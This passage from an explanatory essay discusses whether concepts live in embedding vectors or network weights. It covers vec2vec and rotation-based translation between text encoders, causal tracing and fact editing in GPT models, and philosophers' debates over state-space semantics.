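Without the last two conditions, the translator could produce realistic vectors that belonged to the wrong passages. Removing either condition reduced the success rate to zero in the pair of encoders tested.

To evaluate the translations, the researchers embedded new passages with both encoders. A translation succeeded if the vector nearest to it, among 8,192 in the target space, came from the same passage. "No translation" means using the original vector unchanged.

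| From and to | No translation | vec2vec, general text | vec2vec, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to Granite | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weak evidence for universal structure, because both encoders are based on the same earlier model and their vectors match without any translation. The other rows show strong results on general text, which resembles the training passages, but the results on medical records vary widely. Translations to and from CLIP, which learned partly from pictures, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

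Dar then found that a much simpler map is enough. His method groups the vectors in each space into clusters and calculates the cosines between the cluster centres. It matches the clusters so that the two tables of cosines agree as well as possible, fits a rotation to the matched points and refines it. The refinement averages successive rotations, so the final map is only approximately a rotation. Dar reports that it matches or exceeds vec2vec with 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million, on an ordinary processor. These encoders therefore differ approximately by a rotation, which is how equivalent networks can differ under the rotation argument.

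The successful translations don't necessarily conflict with Gröger and colleagues' finding that different networks' embeddings match only in their neighbourhoods. That study compared pictures with text, whereas the translations were between text encoders with similar purposes. The translations were also imperfect, with average cosines of about 0.74 to 0.92 between translated and true vectors. A translated vector can be some way from its target and still be nearer to it than to 8,191 others.

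In a related result, *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) learned separate embeddings from the brain scans of different people looking at photographs. A rotation could translate one person's embeddings into another's, and finding it did not require matching photographs across people.

Translation is some evidence that the meaning is in the vectors, since the method never uses the encoder that produced them. Jha and colleagues recovered information about the contents of emails from translated embeddings, in up to 80% of cases for some pairs of encoders. But translation works only for a large collection of vectors, because it matches the relations between them, and a single vector has none. With 10,000 embeddings from one of the encoders, the success rate was 1%, compared with 81% for 50,000. Researchers can also read the meaning only because they can query the encoder that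 the target space belongs to, so translation replaces one network with another.

### Can knowledge about a concept be located?

If the network supplies much of a concept's meaning, one might hope to find the weights responsible. The best-known attempt is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

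1. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the second, they add noise to the embeddings of *Space Needle*, so that the model no longer answers *Seattle*.
3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded hidden state, and measure how much of the probability of *Seattle* returns.

Restoring hidden states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect, and the feedforward layers accounted for most of it. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve facts about the subject. They then edited one of them, treating its second matrix *W* as a memory that turns a vector for the subject, the key *k*, into a vector of information about it, the value. To change a fact, they searched for a value *v* that makes the otherwise frozen model give the new answer, and changed the matrix to

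*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

where *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. If we ignore *C* and let *k* be (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The edit therefore spreads to subjects with similar keys, like the fact about onions that spread from chimpanzees to gorillas. With edits of this kind, a model can come to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

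In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing was needed to choose where to edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where restoring the hidden state has the largest effect. They found almost no such relationship. Edits often worked well in layers that tracing had not picked out, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for the fact did.

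Tracing shows which hidden states carry the information when the model recalls a fact, while a successful edit shows where a change can override it. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a suitable addition at many different points can change the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, also in 2023, offered the more specific explanation that an intervention can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They connected this effect to edits like Meng's.

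Location still seems to matter for how thorough an edit is. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues identified the components that look up facts about a subject and edited only those. Compared with edits guided by tracing the output, these edits held up better when the questions took a different form and were harder to undo by further training. Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often failed to update facts that follow from the new one, so changing one answer about the Eiffel Tower is evidently easier than changing everything the model's concept of it involves.

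In a footnote to their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues observe that a network can learn a new fact by changing either the weights that lead out of a pattern or the pattern itself. Changing the pattern also alters its similarity to other patterns, and therefore how the network will generalise. Since either change can produce the same answer, the answer alone doesn't determine whether the fact belongs to the vector or to the weights.

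### The philosophers' version of the dispute

Philosophers argued about much the same question before language models existed. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed a theory, later called state-space semantics, in which a concept is a position or region in a space whose dimensions are the activations of neurons or units. Concepts are similar if their positions are close. For example, orange lies between red and yellow in the space of colours.

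Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that this gives no way to compare concepts across different minds. Two positions can be close only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions correspond. Matching the dimensions by what they represent requires a theory of when two representations have the same content, which the proposal was supposed to provide. If we match them in some other way, it is unclear why closeness should have anything to do with meaning. The rotated network is a clear example, since it behaves identically to the original but has its vector for *tea* in a different place.

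Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) by comparing the distances between vectors instead of their positions. They trained small networks to classify colours, with different ways of coding the input and different numbers of hidden units. For each network they calculated the distances between the hidden vectors of all the colours, then measured how well these distances correlated between pairs of networks. The correlations were often high even though the networks' dimensions had no obvious correspondence. Churchland had already used this work in 1998 to answer Fodor and Lepore, who rejected his answer the following year.

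Laakso and Cottrell had to know which vector in each network belonged to which colour. Dar's and Jha's newer methods don't need this for some text encoders, because they find the correspondence from the arrangement of the vectors alone. This undermines the claim that there is no principled way to compare positions across networks, but the failures with medical records and CLIP show that a correspondence isn't guaranteed to exist.

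Relations between vectors can also fail to determine which vector represents which concept. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, shifting every label by the same number of months leaves the distances between months unchanged, so the circle alone is not enough to identify January. Relations to words such as *ski* and *beach* would distinguish the months, but a matching method would first have to identify those words from their own relations. A larger collection of words makes an accidental match less likely but does not rule one out.

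Even a perfect match between two networks' vectors wouldn't settle what the vectors represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the Platonic hypothesis and connects it to the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous. Suppose an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". If two networks have the same state in the same situations, their similarity scores will be perfect under either reading. The paper suggests looking at the tasks for which a system uses its representations, which would make a vector's meaning depend partly on the network that uses it.

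In *Why Concepts Are (Probably) Vectors* (2024), Steven Piantadosi and colleagues defend vectors as a format for human concepts. They argue that vectors can support judgements of similarity, categories, definitions, relations and even step-by-step procedures, some of which critics had thought required symbols. Their argument is about what a mind can compute by performing operations on vectors, so it could be right even if no vector has a meaning by itself. In a language model that uses Bochkov's binary codes, the argument could not apply to the codes themselves, because the similarity between two codes depends only on how the tokens are numbered. If those models have concepts in vector form, those concepts must be in the vectors that the later layers compute.
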